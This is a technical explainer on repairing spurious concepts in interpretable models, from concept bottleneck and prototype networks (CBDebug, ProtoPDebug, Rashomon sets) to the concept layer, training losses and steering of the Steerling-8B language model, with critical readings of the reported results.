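A gentler edit can avoid some of this damage. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* compares both kinds of edit on ImageNet, using a model that was 81.7% accurate. Replacing all the model's concept values with zeros and ones lowered accuracy to 49.4%. Adding a moderate amount to the value of each concept labelled as present, and leaving the rest alone, raised it to 87.1%. This gentler edit corrected 41.1% of the errors and spoiled 2.7% of the right answers. An edit four times as strong corrected 52.8% of the errors but spoiled 17.3% of the right answers, which lowered overall accuracy because the model had been right far more often than wrong.

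They also ran a control with shuffled concepts, so that the edits were the same size but no longer matched the names. Accuracy was then 81.1%, slightly below the unedited model's. This is good evidence that it matters which concepts are boosted, but weaker evidence that a person could achieve the same gain. The researchers made their training labels by using an object detector to look only for concepts listed for the image's true class. If they labelled the test images the same way, the labels contained a strong hint about the true class, and shuffling would have removed it too.

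In a well-known example, a model classified a photograph as "barbershop" largely because of the concept "a sign that says barbershop", but the photograph contained no such sign. Setting that concept's value to zero corrected the prediction.

This model stores a number for how strongly each concept belongs to each class, and multiplies it by the concept's value in the image. The researchers set the number linking the sign to the class "barbershop" to zero and left the model's estimate for the photograph unchanged. If a developer kept that change, the model would also ignore the sign in photographs of real barbershops, where it is useful evidence. The researchers checked a similar edit to the concept "a customer" on 100 images, where it corrected five answers and made two correct ones wrong.

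### Why the fault comes back

An ordinary concept intervention affects only one image, so it has no such side effects, but it also has no lasting benefit. The concept detector hasn't changed, so it will probably miss the feet of the next waterbird behind reeds, and someone will have to make the same correction again.

Correcting only the feet hides a second fault in the toy example. The corrected score is 0.7, but that includes 1.2 from a sea that isn't there. A careful person would also set "sea background" to 0, and the score would fall to −0.5, the toy model's usual wrong answer for a waterbird on land. That error comes from the model's weights.

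The Sudoku model has a fault of this sort. A board is invalid if it breaks even one rule, but the CBM's label predictor gave boards with two broken rules an average probability of 0.89 of being valid, even when every concept value was correct. Partly for this reason, about 42% of the boards that the model had passed to a person stayed unanswered after the person had checked all 27 concepts, although those checks are enough to determine whether a board is valid.

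Case-by-case correction also requires someone who knows the true value and notices that the model has it wrong. Bogani and colleagues' participants left most of the misread sparrow concepts unchanged. In most of the experiments with perfect corrections, the true values came from a dataset. A hospital has no such dataset for a new patient, so it needs a clinician who can judge the concept reliably and has time to look.

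A permanent edit can save that time, but it may also make later corrections less useful. In the balanced robot test, the researchers forced the weight on "has knees" to zero, as a developer might plausibly do because the detector couldn't recognise knees. This made the CBM more accurate when no one corrected its concepts. But correcting every concept now improved its accuracy by only one or two percentage points, compared with about eight before, because the model could no longer use corrections to "has knees".

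## Removing a wrong concept from the whole model

Concept removal means deleting a concept from the label predictor so that it no longer affects any prediction. If the predictor is a weighted sum, this only requires setting the concept's weight to zero, which takes seconds and doesn't have to be repeated for each picture. But after "sea background" was deleted from the toy bird classifier, the model called every bird a landbird until someone refitted the constant. Researchers have had much the same problem with real models.

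### Thirty people and nine planted faults

Yuksekgonul and colleagues started with faults they had planted themselves by training post-hoc CBMs on misleading data from MetaShift, a collection of photographs sorted by what else is in the picture. In one case, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog, while the test photographs of tables contained cats instead. Across ten cases like this, the models recognised 65.6% of the test photographs in the affected class. Setting the weight between "dog" and "table" to zero, and doing the equivalent in the other cases, raised this only to 68.6%.

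Deletion alone puts the affected class at a disadvantage. Suppose the positive weights for "table" are 3 for "dog", 2 for "legs" and 1 for "wood". Without the dog they add up to 3 instead of 6, while the competing classes keep all their weights. So the researchers also multiplied each remaining positive weight by

1 + (total of the deleted weights) / (total of the remaining weights)

which is 1 + 3/3 = 2 here. The weights become 4 and 2, and the total is 6 again. Rescaling does roughly the job that refitting the constant does in the toy model, and it raised accuracy to 75.0%. Further training on photographs from the test setting reached 85.9%. The version of the model with a residual gained less from the same edit (65.7% to 71.3%), probably because the residual still carried information about the dog.

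They then asked 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers to choose which concepts to delete. Each person worked through nine new cases, such as a model whose training photographs of keyboards all contained a cat. The screen showed the class that needed fixing and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for it. Participants didn't know which correlation had been planted, and they saw no accuracy figures until the end. On average, they deleted between three and four concepts and took 34 seconds per case.

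| Edit | Accuracy on the affected class |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| Random deletion from the same ten concepts | 60.4% |
| Deletion by people | 71.9% |
| Greedy deletion, guided by test accuracy | 74.0% |
| Further training on photographs from the test setting | 82.4% |

The random deletions removed as many concepts as each person had, so the 11.5-point gap between random and human choices must come from which concepts people picked. Many later studies lack this control. All 30 participants improved the models on average, although only eight did so in every case. The gains don't seem to have lowered accuracy on other classes. For the model that had learned to associate beds with dogs, accuracy on beds rose from 72.0% to 83.0%, and accuracy over all five classes rose from 86.0% to 87.8%.

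The gains were uneven, though. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 78.7% on keyboards, but only from 42.0% to 45.9% on televisions, which the training photographs always showed with a fireplace. Greedy deletion reached only 48.3% on televisions, even though it could use the test results, whereas further training reached 88.0%. So even with better judgement, the participants could have done little about the fault with televisions by deleting a few of the ten concepts on the screen.

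Participants also had help that someone debugging a real model wouldn't get. They knew which class was faulty, and the planted correlation held in every training photograph of that class. But deletion, unlike further training, needs no labelled photographs from the new setting. Someone who has such photographs should probably train on them, but without them, deletion can still gain about ten points in half a minute.

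### Forbidding a patch

In patch networks such as Chen and colleagues' bird classifier, a deleted patch can come back during further training, as in the example of the yellow square. The group that proposed keeping a memory of rejected concepts later built a working version, ProtoPDebug, described in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022).

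A person looks at each patch alongside the training images that resemble it most, and marks the patches that show something irrelevant. The program cuts out the region of the image responsible for the match and adds it to a list of forbidden examples. Then it trains the network further with an extra penalty, the forgetting loss:

average over classes of (the highest similarity between any patch of the class and any example forbidden for that class)

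The similarity of two patches depends on the distance d between their internal representations:

log(d² + 1) − log(d² + ε)

where ε is a small constant. With ε = 0.0001, an exact copy of a forbidden example has a similarity of 9.2, and a patch at a distance of 1 has a similarity of 0.7. The network therefore pays heavily for relearning the forbidden patch and very little for using something clearly different. A matching "remembering" loss rewards it for keeping patches that the person has approved.

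In a test with five bird species, the researchers put coloured squares on the training images of three species and left them off the test images. ProtoPDebug needed only one forbidden example per square to match a network trained on clean images. An earlier method, in which people outline the relevant pixels, did not match that network even with outlines for every training image.

Natural backgrounds took more work. For five species with strongly misleading backgrounds, the network first learned patches of sky and tree branches. After someone rejected the branches for one species, the network learned a chain instead, which also had to be corrected. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.56 to 0.62.

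Bontempelli and colleagues also tried to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, where networks tend to rely on annotations and other traces of how a hospital made the image. On X-rays from sources not used in training, F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54, which is a large improvement, but the model is still poor. About a third of the test X-rays showed COVID-19, so if the score is for the COVID-19 class alone, labeling every X-ray as COVID-19 would score 0.51.

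### How deletion and retraining go wrong

Enouen and Galhotra ran the most thorough comparison of these repairs. They trained a post-hoc CBM, whose concepts are phrases such as "hooked seabird beak", and PIP-Net, a patch network. The datasets were Waterbirds and a version of MetaShift in which the task is to tell cats from dogs and the misleading clue is whether the photo was taken indoors. Six computer-science graduate students then marked the concepts in each model that looked spurious.

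Deleting the marked concepts raised PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds slightly, from 71.9% to 74.4%. In the post-hoc CBM, the same step lowered worst-group accuracy from 25.8% to 13.9%.

Enouen and Galhotra suspect that the number of concepts explains the difference. PIP-Net used roughly 100 to 200, so it still had plenty of bird features after losing its background patches. The post-hoc CBM used only 10 to 30, and it had relied so heavily on backgrounds that it made little use of the birds. When the language model GPT-3.5 marked the concepts instead of the students, it marked more of them, and deleting them cut worst-group accuracy to 2.5% while average accuracy stayed near 65%. These results would be expected if the edited model gave nearly every bird the same answer, as the toy model did.

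The next step after deleting the concepts is to retrain the model without them on the original photographs. This raised the post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy to 33.2%, which is higher than before the edit but still below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. For PIP-Net, retraining undid most of the gain from deletion and left worst-group accuracy at 72.5%.

The reason is that people see only the concepts the model is using at the time. The post-hoc CBM picks its concepts from a bank of several hundred, and training keeps most of their weights at zero. The original model's most important concepts for waterbirds included "beach", "sea" and "harbor". After users removed the background concepts they could see, retraining gave a large weight to "water", and "bamboo" became one of the top concepts for landbirds. In the cat and dog model, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase".

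This is unsurprising because 95% of the waterbirds in the photographs are still on water. Any concept that tracks the background therefore still predicts the answer, and the model will learn to use it during training. A person could also delete "water" and "bamboo" and retrain again, but with several hundred concepts in the bank, this could take many rounds.

### Label, reweight, augment

Enouen and Galhotra's three-step repair, CBDebug, instead changes the training data so that the background no longer predicts the answer.

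The first step turns a person's judgement about concepts into information about individual images. If someone has marked "sea" and "forest", the program runs every training image through the existing concept detector and records each image's scores for those two concepts, so nobody has to label backgrounds by hand.

The second step gives each image a weight, which determines how much it counts in training. The program makes two copies of the data. In one copy, each image's scores for the marked concepts stay paired with its correct answer. In the other, the program shuffles the answers at random, which breaks any link between answer and background. It then trains a small classifier to guess which copy a given pair came from. If n is the estimated probability that the pair came from the shuffled copy, the image's weight is

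u = n / (1 − n)

Suppose half the birds are waterbirds, 95% of each type appear on their usual background, and the marked concepts identify the background perfectly. Waterbirds on water then make up 47.5% of the real data but only 25% of the shuffled data, because half the answers are "waterbird", half the backgrounds are water, and shuffling makes the two unrelated.

| Image | Share of real data | Share of shuffled data | n | Weight u |
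|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 47.5% | 25% | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Waterbird on land | 2.5% | 25% | 0.91 | 10 |
| Landbird on land | 47.5% | 25% | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Landbird on water | 2.5% | 25% | 0.91 | 10 |

Multiplying each group's share of the real data by its weight gives 25% for all four groups. The background now carries no information about the answer, so a model gains nothing by relying on it. The model also gains nothing by relying on "water" or "bamboo", even if nobody has marked them, because they were useful only as clues to the background.

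In practice the weights are less extreme. For one user's choices on Waterbirds, the average weight was 7.1 for waterbirds on land and 0.6 for waterbirds on water. Given the group sizes in the training set, perfect knowledge of the backgrounds would produce weights of about 14.7 and 0.27. The actual weights raise the share of waterbirds' influence on training that comes from waterbirds on land from 5% to about 39%, but full independence would require 74%. The reweighting therefore removed much of the correlation in this case, but far from all of it, probably because the scores for the marked concepts only roughly indicate the background.

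Sagawa and colleagues' method for improving performance on the worst group requires every image to belong to a definite group. Concept scores are continuous, and a person may mark a dozen concepts, so Enouen and Galhotra chose a weighting method that can use the scores as they are.

The third step, augmentation, is there because a few images with very large weights can make training unstable. A model could simply memorise the few waterbirds on land, for example. So the program also alters some of the typical images. It might blend a photograph of a waterbird at sea with a picture of bamboo while keeping the answer "waterbird". The probability of altering an image is

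((largest weight − the image's weight) / (largest weight − smallest weight))²

The worked example assigns 1 to images of birds on their usual background, which are altered, and 0 to the exceptions, which are already useful and stay unchanged. For the post-hoc CBM, the altered image is three-quarters original and one-quarter concept picture. For PIP-Net, the program pastes five patches showing marked concepts into the image.

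Finally, the program retrains the model on the altered and reweighted images. It retrains all of PIP-Net but only the label predictor of the post-hoc CBM, whose concept detectors stay fixed.

### What the six users' choices achieved

The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over the six users' sessions. ProtoPDebug works by changing the concept detectors, so it has no entry for the post-hoc CBM.

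| Repair | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, cats and dogs | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 84.5% | 71.9% | 52.4% |
| Deletion alone | 13.9% | 73.9% | 74.4% | 55.0% |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 33.2% | 84.4% | 72.5% | 53.3% |
| ProtoPDebug | – | – | 71.6% | 52.4% |
| Reweighting alone | 55.6% | 87.3% | 74.2% | 56.1% |
| Augmentation alone | 25.9% | 86.3% | 75.5% | 55.6% |
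| CBDebug | 51.9% | 89.3% | 79.4% | 57.3% |

CBDebug improved on the original model in all four columns. Average accuracy also rose, and on Waterbirds it increased from 92.3% to 93.7% for PIP-Net and from 63.5% to 73.6% for the post-hoc CBM. The PIP-Net result on Waterbirds is the most convincing because the repaired model is reasonably good and the gain is larger than the variation between sessions. CBDebug also beat two methods that use no concept feedback, the better of which reached 75.4%.

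The post-hoc CBM's 26-point gain on Waterbirds is the largest in the table, but it is less impressive than it looks because it brings worst-group accuracy to only 51.9%, about the same as random guessing. The model was systematically wrong about birds on unusual backgrounds, and now it can't classify them. It relies less on the background, but it hasn't learned enough about the birds themselves to classify them without it.

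ProtoPDebug's failure here is odd, given how well it did against coloured squares. It possibly did better there because a square of a given colour looks the same in every image, so a single forbidden example covers all of them. The land backgrounds in Waterbirds include many kinds of vegetation, and a network forbidden to use one clump of bamboo can easily use another. Reweighting avoids this weakness because it makes all backgrounds less useful at once.

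The concept lists changed in the right direction after CBDebug. The post-hoc CBM's top concepts for waterbirds became "duck-like body", "hooked seabird beak", "orange wings", "orange eyes" and "orange nape". The list no longer includes any backgrounds, though the three orange concepts may not fit waterbirds well. In a model that distinguishes blond from dark hair, CBDebug removed "male face" from the top concepts for dark hair and added "dark color", but also "granite", "mirror" and "house".

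### Reasons for caution

The results vary widely. For the post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, CBDebug's worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 16 points across sessions, so a developer who runs it once could plausibly get 36% or 68%. Enouen and Galhotra acknowledge that this model is very sensitive to chance in training.

Augmentation doesn't always help. For the post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, reweighting alone had higher worst-group accuracy than the full method (55.6% vs. 51.9%) and higher average accuracy (80.0% vs. 73.6%). The difference in worst-group accuracy is well within the noise, but reweighting alone also did better when GPT-3.5 marked the concepts. For PIP-Net, the full method was clearly better, so a developer would have to try both.

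Helping the worst group can also lower accuracy elsewhere. Enouen and Galhotra used GPT-3.5's markings to repair the hair-colour model, which they had trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which gender is a misleading clue. Worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. Reweighting alone did better on both, at 53.3% and 73.9%. A developer who cares about blond men will accept the lower average accuracy, but the repair fails the strict test of doing little other damage.

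Two users marked the spurious concepts in each trained model, and they often disagreed. For PIP-Net, they agreed 97.9% of the time on Waterbirds and 82.4% on cats and dogs, but for the post-hoc CBM they agreed only 51.4% and 44.8% of the time. If these figures are the share of concepts on which both users gave the same verdict, agreement for the post-hoc CBM was about what random marking would produce.

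People seem to find it easier to judge a picture of bamboo than a phrase. "Green primary color" might describe a bird or the leaves behind it, and the phrase alone doesn't show which of them the variable responds to. If someone marks a real bird feature by mistake, CBDebug will train the model to do without it. Enouen and Galhotra point out that their method worked reasonably well on average despite the disagreement, but the disagreement may also be one source of the large variation between sessions.

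Yuksekgonul and colleagues report results for randomly chosen concepts, but the CBDebug paper doesn't. That control would be especially useful with agreement this low. Some of CBDebug's benefit might come from blending and reweighting images in almost any way.

The faults were also known in advance, because researchers chose these datasets for their documented shortcuts. The instructions warned the students about spurious correlations, giving the example of a wolf classifier that relies on snow. For the post-hoc CBM, Enouen and Galhotra had added potentially spurious concepts such as "beach" to the bank, partly so that there would be something to find. If the bank had contained only bird features, the model might still have picked up the background through concept leakage, but the students would have had no background concept to mark.

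CBDebug also treats a marked concept as spurious for every class. Snow may be a fair clue for "ski slope" but a misleading one for "wolf", and a person can't express that difference with a single yes or no. ProtoPDebug allows this distinction because its list of forbidden examples can differ by class.

### Removing concepts without retraining

Retraining a large model each time someone rejects a concept is slow. In *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hu, Ren and colleagues (2024) instead estimate the result of retraining, using influence functions, which other researchers have used to trace faults to training data. Influence functions compare models of the same size, but a model without the concept has fewer parameters. Hu and Ren's team therefore keeps the deleted concept's place and fills it with zeros, which contribute nothing to a weighted sum. They estimate how the concept detector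 would change, then how the label predictor would adapt to the new detector, and finally drop the zeros.

On knee X-rays, retraining after removing one concept took 259 minutes, while the estimate took 2.4 minutes. The F1 scores were almost the same, at 0.845 and 0.840. On birds, with ten concepts removed, the time fell from 87 minutes to under one, again with little difference in F1.

However, these experiments removed concepts chosen at random, so they test how fast the method is, not whether it repairs a faulty model. The method aims to reproduce the result of retraining on the original data. If retraining replaces "sea" with "water", a perfect estimate of retraining will make the same replacement a hundred times faster.

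Hu and colleagues also ranked the bird concepts by influence. Removing the ten most influential lowered F1 by more than 0.025, and removing the ten least influential changed it by less than 0.005. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models*, the successor to their paper, reports a similar result and suggests that removing the least influential concepts keeps a model from relying too much on spurious features. This seems backwards, because a harmful spurious concept is one the model relies on, so it should rank near the top. Influence alone can't distinguish it from a legitimate concept that also ranks high.

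In the successor, the researchers did test whether they could repair actual damage. They gave 10% of the bird photographs a wrong species label, which left the model 77.3% accurate. Removing the influence of those photographs by estimation raised accuracy to 79.6%, nearly as high as retraining did. They also removed the bad photographs in ten rounds, each starting from the previous estimate, to see whether the errors would build up. After the last round, the edited model was within 0.2 percentage points of a retrained one. This is encouraging for anyone maintaining a model over several years, although the researchers knew exactly which labels were wrong.

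Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, avoid retraining in another way. Many different models usually fit the same data about equally well, and statisticians call a collection of such models a Rashomon set. The researchers train one patch network, hold its patches fixed, and work out which settings of the final weights would be nearly as good as the best one. Close to the best weights w*, these are the weights w that satisfy

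½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ tolerance

where H is the Hessian, the same measure of the loss's curvature that influence functions use. Geometrically, the acceptable weights fill an ellipsoid, a stretched ball. To remove a patch, the program looks for a point inside the ellipsoid where that patch's weight is zero.

An invented example with two patches shows why this beats plain deletion. Let a and b be their weights, and suppose that both patches respond to much the same feature, so that the loss rises above its minimum by

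(a + b − 4)² + 0.01 (a − b)²

The best weights are a = 2 and b = 2. Setting a to zero and leaving b alone raises the loss by 4.04. But if b can change too, its best value is about 3.96, and the loss rises by only 0.16. With a tolerance of 0.2, the program would delete the first patch and almost double the weight of the second. In one of the real bird models, deleting a patch also roughly doubled the weight of another.

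Donnelly and colleagues put a coloured square on every training image of 100 bird species, using a different colour for each. They recruited 31 people online and asked them to remove every patch that focused entirely on a square. On average, people removed 81 patches in 34 minutes, and only 2.1 of those minutes were computing time. The researchers then applied other methods to the same choices:

| Method | Computing time | Average change in accuracy |
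|---|---|---|
| Choosing from the Rashomon set | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 points |
| Deletion alone | Almost none | −6.4 points |
| Deletion and retraining of the final weights | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 points |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 points |

ProtoPDebug's results had a standard deviation of 10 points, so it sometimes did serious damage. The version of retraining in the third row only penalises the use of deleted patches, and in separate tests with the same procedure, some of those patches regained their weight. Choosing a model from the Rashomon set guarantees that a deleted patch keeps a weight of zero.

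The study shows that people without special training can find and remove obvious faults quickly. It is weaker evidence that the models improved. If the images used to measure accuracy had no squares on them, a model that stopped relying on squares should have become more accurate, but it didn't. If they did have squares, measuring accuracy couldn't show whether the fault was gone.

In a test on skin lesions, the researchers themselves judged 10 of a model's 21 patches to be duplicates or to show something other than the lesion. They removed nine, and accuracy went from 70.4% to 71.0%. The program reported that it couldn't remove the tenth without a substantial loss. When they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

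A warning like this would have helped anyone who deleted "sea" from the post-hoc CBM and made it worse. But the program evaluates models by how well they fit the training data. When nearly all the waterbirds in that data are on water, a model that ignores the background may fit noticeably worse than one that uses it, and the program could then refuse a deletion that the model needs. A refusal means that the patch improves the fit to the training data, which a harmful shortcut also does. The program can look for substitutes by randomly sampling new patches from the training images. If none is good enough, the developer has to change the data, either by reweighting it or by photographing more waterbirds on land.

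## How a language model is built so that its concepts can be edited

Retraining a bird classifier after deleting a concept takes an hour or two. The main training run for Steerling-8B, the language model that Guide Labs released in February 2026, took about 21 days on 320 processors. Repeating that every time a concept turns out to be misleading is impractical, so being able to edit the finished model matters much more for a language model. An editable language model is also harder to build than a bird classifier, which picks one answer using 112 concepts. The language model picks hundreds of tokens per reply, and its concepts have to cover nearly everything people write about.

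### Writing by filling in blanks

Most language models write from left to right, one token at a time. Steerling-8B is instead a masked diffusion model. During training, a program replaces a random share of the tokens in a text with a blank, called the mask token, and the model learns to predict the original tokens. To write, the model starts with a block of 64 blanks, predicts all of them, keeps the prediction with the highest confidence, and repeats this for the remaining blanks until the block is full. Then it starts the next block.

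Madsen and colleagues chose this design for two reasons. A concept usually takes several words to express, and the model can put those words wherever they fit in the block. The mask token also gives the model a learned way to represent "no information here", which helps measure how much a word in the prompt mattered.

### Taking the hidden state apart

For each position in the text, the main network produces a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model has a final layer that turns h directly into a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Steerling-8B has a concept layer in between, which writes h as a sum of three parts:

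h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, comes from 33,732 known concepts, which had names before training. The second, û, comes from about 101,000 unknown concepts, which the model developed during training. The residual ε is whatever is left.

Each known concept has an activation k between 0 and 1, which the layer estimates from h, and an embedding K, a list of 4,096 numbers that is the same for every text. The layer multiplies each embedding by its activation and adds up the results:

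k̂ = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + …

It computes û the same way from the unknown concepts' activations and embeddings. For each token, the sums include at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts.

The final layer stores a list of weights W for each token y. The logit is the dot product of h and W, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The dot product of a sum equals the sum of the dot products, so

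logit of y = k̂·W + û·W + ε·W

This equation is exact, and the first two terms split further into one contribution per concept.

This invented example uses lists of two numbers instead of 4,096. Someone describes chest pain, and the model chooses between the words "urgent" and "rest". The hidden state is (2, 1). The known concept "medical risk" has an activation of 0.8 and an embedding of (1, 1). A single unknown concept has an activation of 0.5 and an embedding of (2, 0). The weights are (1, 2) for "urgent" and (2, −1) for "rest".

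| Source | Part of h | Adds to "urgent" | Adds to "rest" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical risk | (0.8, 0.8) | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Unknown concept | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Residual | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Total | (2, 1) | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The model ranks "urgent" above "rest". The unknown concept adds to "urgent" but adds twice as much to "rest", so on balance it favors "rest", which the contributions to "urgent" alone would not show. For debugging, it is therefore safer to compare a concept's contributions to two competing tokens than to look at its contribution to one.

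Setting "medical risk" to zero lowers the logits to 1.6 for "urgent" and 2.2 for "rest", so the model's answer changes from "urgent" to "rest". This works only if the residual stays at (0.2, 0.2). If the software recalculated the residual after the edit, the residual would grow by the amount removed, and the logits would return to 4 and 3.

In a finished model that nobody edits, the concept layer doesn't change the output, because it splits h into parts and recombines them into the same h. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier design without a residual, in which the final layer received only k̂ + û. That model lost any information the concepts missed, much as an ordinary CBM does. The released model keeps this information in the residual, so its concepts carry information only to the extent that training makes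 them do so.

### Labelling 11 billion passages

Training a known concept requires text labelled with that concept. Nobody could label over a trillion tokens by hand, so Guide Labs built Atlas, a system that labels them automatically. Madsen and colleagues describe Atlas in the June version of their report.

The researchers cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages, typically about 150 tokens long for ordinary text and 256 for mathematics and code. A language model, Mistral Small, gave each passage 10 to 15 free-form tags. A passage about catching rare Pokémon, for example, got tags such as "video-games", "how-to" and "streaks". This produced about 14 million different tags, which a program sorted into 80,000 clusters of similar ones. The researchers discarded about 17,000 clusters whose tags didn't belong together. Mistral Small wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each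 of the rest, and several rounds of merging near-duplicates reduced the list to about 33,600 concepts.

Short lists of tones, references to demographic groups and "alignment-relevant" categories brought the total to 33,732. The alignment-relevant list has only eight labels, which is not many for a model whose makers advertise editing harmful behaviour. Science is the largest subject, with 38% of the concepts, and medicine has 8%. Basu and colleagues mistakenly describe all 33,732 as medical concepts.

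A smaller model then learned to assign concepts to new text by training on 2.3 million of the passages, which another model had tagged. The smaller model labelled the roughly 11 billion passages in the training data, and Steerling-8B learned its concepts from those labels.

The smaller model's labels were less accurate than the original tags. A language model rated how present each concept was in the text, from 1 (not present) to 5 (central to the text), and gave the original tags an average of 3.62 and the smaller model's labels an average of 2.94. A score of 3 means the concept is moderately present, and 2 means a weak or passing connection. People who rated small samples from the earlier stages scored them about 0.4 points higher than the model did. Madsen and colleagues counted any score of 2 or more as a success. That threshold makes sense if the aim is to catch every concept, but it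 is lenient for labels that are supposed to determine what a variable means.

The human study of the concept library tested the names and not these labels. The typical words that people saw for each concept were those with the highest

lift = (frequency in passages with the label) / (frequency in all passages)

Besides the machine-written and human-written names, people rated names taken from similar but different concepts. The names from other concepts scored only 2.72 and 2.08 out of 5, far below the machine-written and human-written ones, so the raters were not just approving anything that sounded plausible. But the people who judged whether a word list formed a recognisable concept were unanimous for only 53% of the concepts. Madsen and colleagues accept that the study supports the naming procedure but doesn't show that each name is correct.

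### What each training loss does

Steerling-8B's main training combined four losses with equal weight. The language-modelling loss rewards correct guesses for the blanks, as in any masked diffusion model.

The concept loss rewards activations that match the labels. A label covers a whole passage, so it doesn't identify the words that express the concept. The loss therefore combines the activations at all the blanks in a passage into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

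P = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − kₙ)

Here k₁ to kₙ are one concept's activations at n different positions. If a single activation is 0.95, P is at least 0.95, but 100 activations of 0.03 also give a P of about 0.95. The model can therefore satisfy the label "medical risk" without identifying which words in the passage are about risk. The loss also treats a missing label as meaning the concept is absent, so when the labelling model misses a concept, Steerling-8B learns to miss it too.

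The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to supply the part of the hidden state that the correct known concepts would not. Without this loss, the residual could easily absorb all of it.

The independence loss discourages the unknown concepts from duplicating the known ones by penalising correlation between û and k̂. It measures only linear correlation, so û and k̂ could still share information in nonlinear ways.

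In short later phases, Madsen and colleagues taught the model to respond to steering by adding a concept's embedding to the hidden states and training with two further losses. One loss rewarded the concept layer for activating that concept, and the other rewarded the model for giving more probability to the concept's typical words. These phases did use labels for individual tokens, but only on a dataset of about 400 million tokens, or 0.03% of the 1.35 trillion in the whole training run.

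### Did the training work?

Madsen and colleagues tracked four measures on held-out text. The last column shows the model after further training to follow instructions.

| Measure | Better if | After main training | After mid-training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Share of logits from concepts | Higher | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
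| Match between names and promoted tokens (out of 5) | Higher | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The low concept loss is weak evidence of accuracy because it is an average over all 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. The labelling model assigned about eight concepts per passage in tests. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also have a loss of about 0.002.

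The February release post, *Steerling-8B*, reports a more informative figure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 96.2% is much better than chance but still allows many false alarms when a concept is rare. If Guide Labs calculated the figure separately for each concept, then for a concept that appears in one passage in 4,000, about 150 passages without the label would typically outrank the one that has it.

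Worryingly, instruction training nearly doubled the independence loss, which means that the known and unknown concepts overlap more in the version that people would talk to. Suppressing a known concept in that version may leave much of the same information in the unknown ones. Madsen and colleagues aren't sure why the loss increased. They suggest that assistants' replies express different concepts from the users' messages around them, which may make the concepts harder to predict.

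### Three ways to read an output

When Steerling-8B produces a bad output, a developer can use separate tools to check which words in the prompt mattered, which concepts contributed, and which training text the output resembles.

The tool for input words compares each word with the mask token. It starts with the mask token's embedding, E₀, and moves in small steps to the word's own embedding, E₁. At each step it measures the gradient, which here describes how fast the logit changes as the embedding changes. The word's score is

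(E₁ − E₀) · (average gradient over the steps)

This method is called integrated gradients. Researchers often start from a list of zeros, which a model never receives in training, whereas Steerling-8B was trained on many inputs containing the mask token. Madsen and colleagues' description of the whole path as familiar to the model seems too strong, because training never included an embedding halfway between the mask token and a word. When a diagnosis depends on one word, it would be safer to replace that word with the mask token and run the model again.

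The concept tool uses the exact sum. It adds up each concept's contributions to the tokens the model wrote in a passage, then ranks the concepts by their totals. Adding over a passage makes the list shorter but can hide a fault in a single word. A concept that adds 3 to one token's logit and subtracts 3 from another's gets a total of zero, even if the first of those tokens made the advice dangerous.

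The third tool searches the training data. It averages the hidden states over a passage of output, and a small network converts the resulting 4,096 numbers into a list of 1,024. The tool then looks for the nearest matches among the 11 billion stored passages, which a separate embedding model has already converted into lists of the same length.

Guide Labs' March 2026 post *Alignment Without Retraining*, like Adebayo's essay, overstates what this search finds. It describes the results as "specific training documents that shaped" the output, but in June Madsen and colleagues claimed only similarity, not influence.

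For a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, one of the March post's examples, the search returned a passage about disproving statements by counterexample, which is a different technique. The model would very probably still be able to produce the proof without that passage in its training data.

Madsen and colleagues describe the retrieved passages as similar according to the model's own internal representation, but the stored lists come from the separate embedding model. The search therefore finds passages that are similar according to the embedding model, provided that the small network converts the hidden states accurately. They report that the search found the right passage among its top ten results 96.8% of the time, but the queries were passages already in the index, so the test checked the lookup and not the conversion. For someone debugging a model, the retrieved text is only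 a reasonable place to start looking for bad data.

### Amplifying a concept

To push the model towards a concept, Madsen and colleagues scale the concept's embedding to length 1, which gives a direction e. They then add a multiple of it to the hidden state at every position that is still blank:

new h = h + γe

They repeat this at a chosen layer of the main network and every layer after it, so the push builds up. Nguyen (2026) explains in *Steering Interpretable Language Models* that restricting the edit to blanks matches the training, and that it protects text quality because the push fades as the blanks fill up.

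The same γ would affect some concepts far more than others, so they set it separately for each:

γ = τ / (largest dot product of e with any token's weights)

With τ = 10, a concept whose largest dot product is 0.5 gets γ = 20, and one whose largest is 2 gets γ = 5. In both cases, adding γe once to the final hidden state would raise the most affected token's logit by 10.

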